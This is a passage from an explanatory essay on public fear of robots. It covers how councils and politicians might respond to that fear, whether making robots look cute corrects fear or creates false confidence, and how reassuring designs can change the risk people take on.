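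The council might also treat the fear as a fact its policy must accommodate. Some older residents may stop walking to the shops, which harms them even if the robots have never touched anyone. The council could reasonably start with a few streets or keep the robots off the pavement at busy times, then relax the rules as people get used to them. It can do this without pretending that the robots are dangerous. British officials treated fear this way when they worried that the public would reject robotics, although they mainly wanted to protect the economy.

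Finally, people can use the fear to win political support. A councillor could cite the survey to help pass a rule that makes companies report every collision. Her opponent could cite it to get the robots banned and protect his brother's courier firm. The 60% figure makes both proposals easier to pass but doesn't show which is better. Politicians may never pass a sensible rule without some public pressure, so campaigners aren't wrong to use the fear, as long as they have separate evidence that the rule would work.

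### Making robots look harmless

A company can also try to get rid of the fear by changing how its robot looks. In an essay on Edge, a writer with a marketing background says an early driverless car looked like "a puppy on wheels", with wide eyes and a button nose. He admires the design but notes that cuteness has little to do with how dangerous the car is. He can't decide whether the design is a "mental patch", which corrects an unreasonable fear, or a "mental hack", which gives people false confidence.

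The same car was also small, light and fairly slow, which makes a crash less harmful, so one design can lower both fear and risk. To separate the two effects, we can ask whether a feature, such as a speed limiter rather than a button nose, would still protect people if they couldn't see it.

Making a robot more reassuring without making it safer isn't always wrong. If a hospital robot is already safe, a friendly face may help a nervous child accept treatment. The fourth British principle forbids only the use of an illusion to exploit vulnerable people. Some roboticists object even to this rule, because they think a companion robot can't make a lonely person less depressed without deceiving her. Bryson replies that they would have to show this by experiment, since people become very attached to characters in novels while knowing that they aren't real.

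Reducing fear can also increase risk. Suppose a robot arm injures someone once in every 10,000 hours that people spend within its reach. Giving the arm a friendly face doesn't change that rate, but if it makes workers comfortable enough to spend twice as long within reach, injuries double. Painting a smile on both arms in the warehouse might stop Dilip from backing into a forklift, but it might also tempt Owen to walk up to the arm with the faulty sensor.
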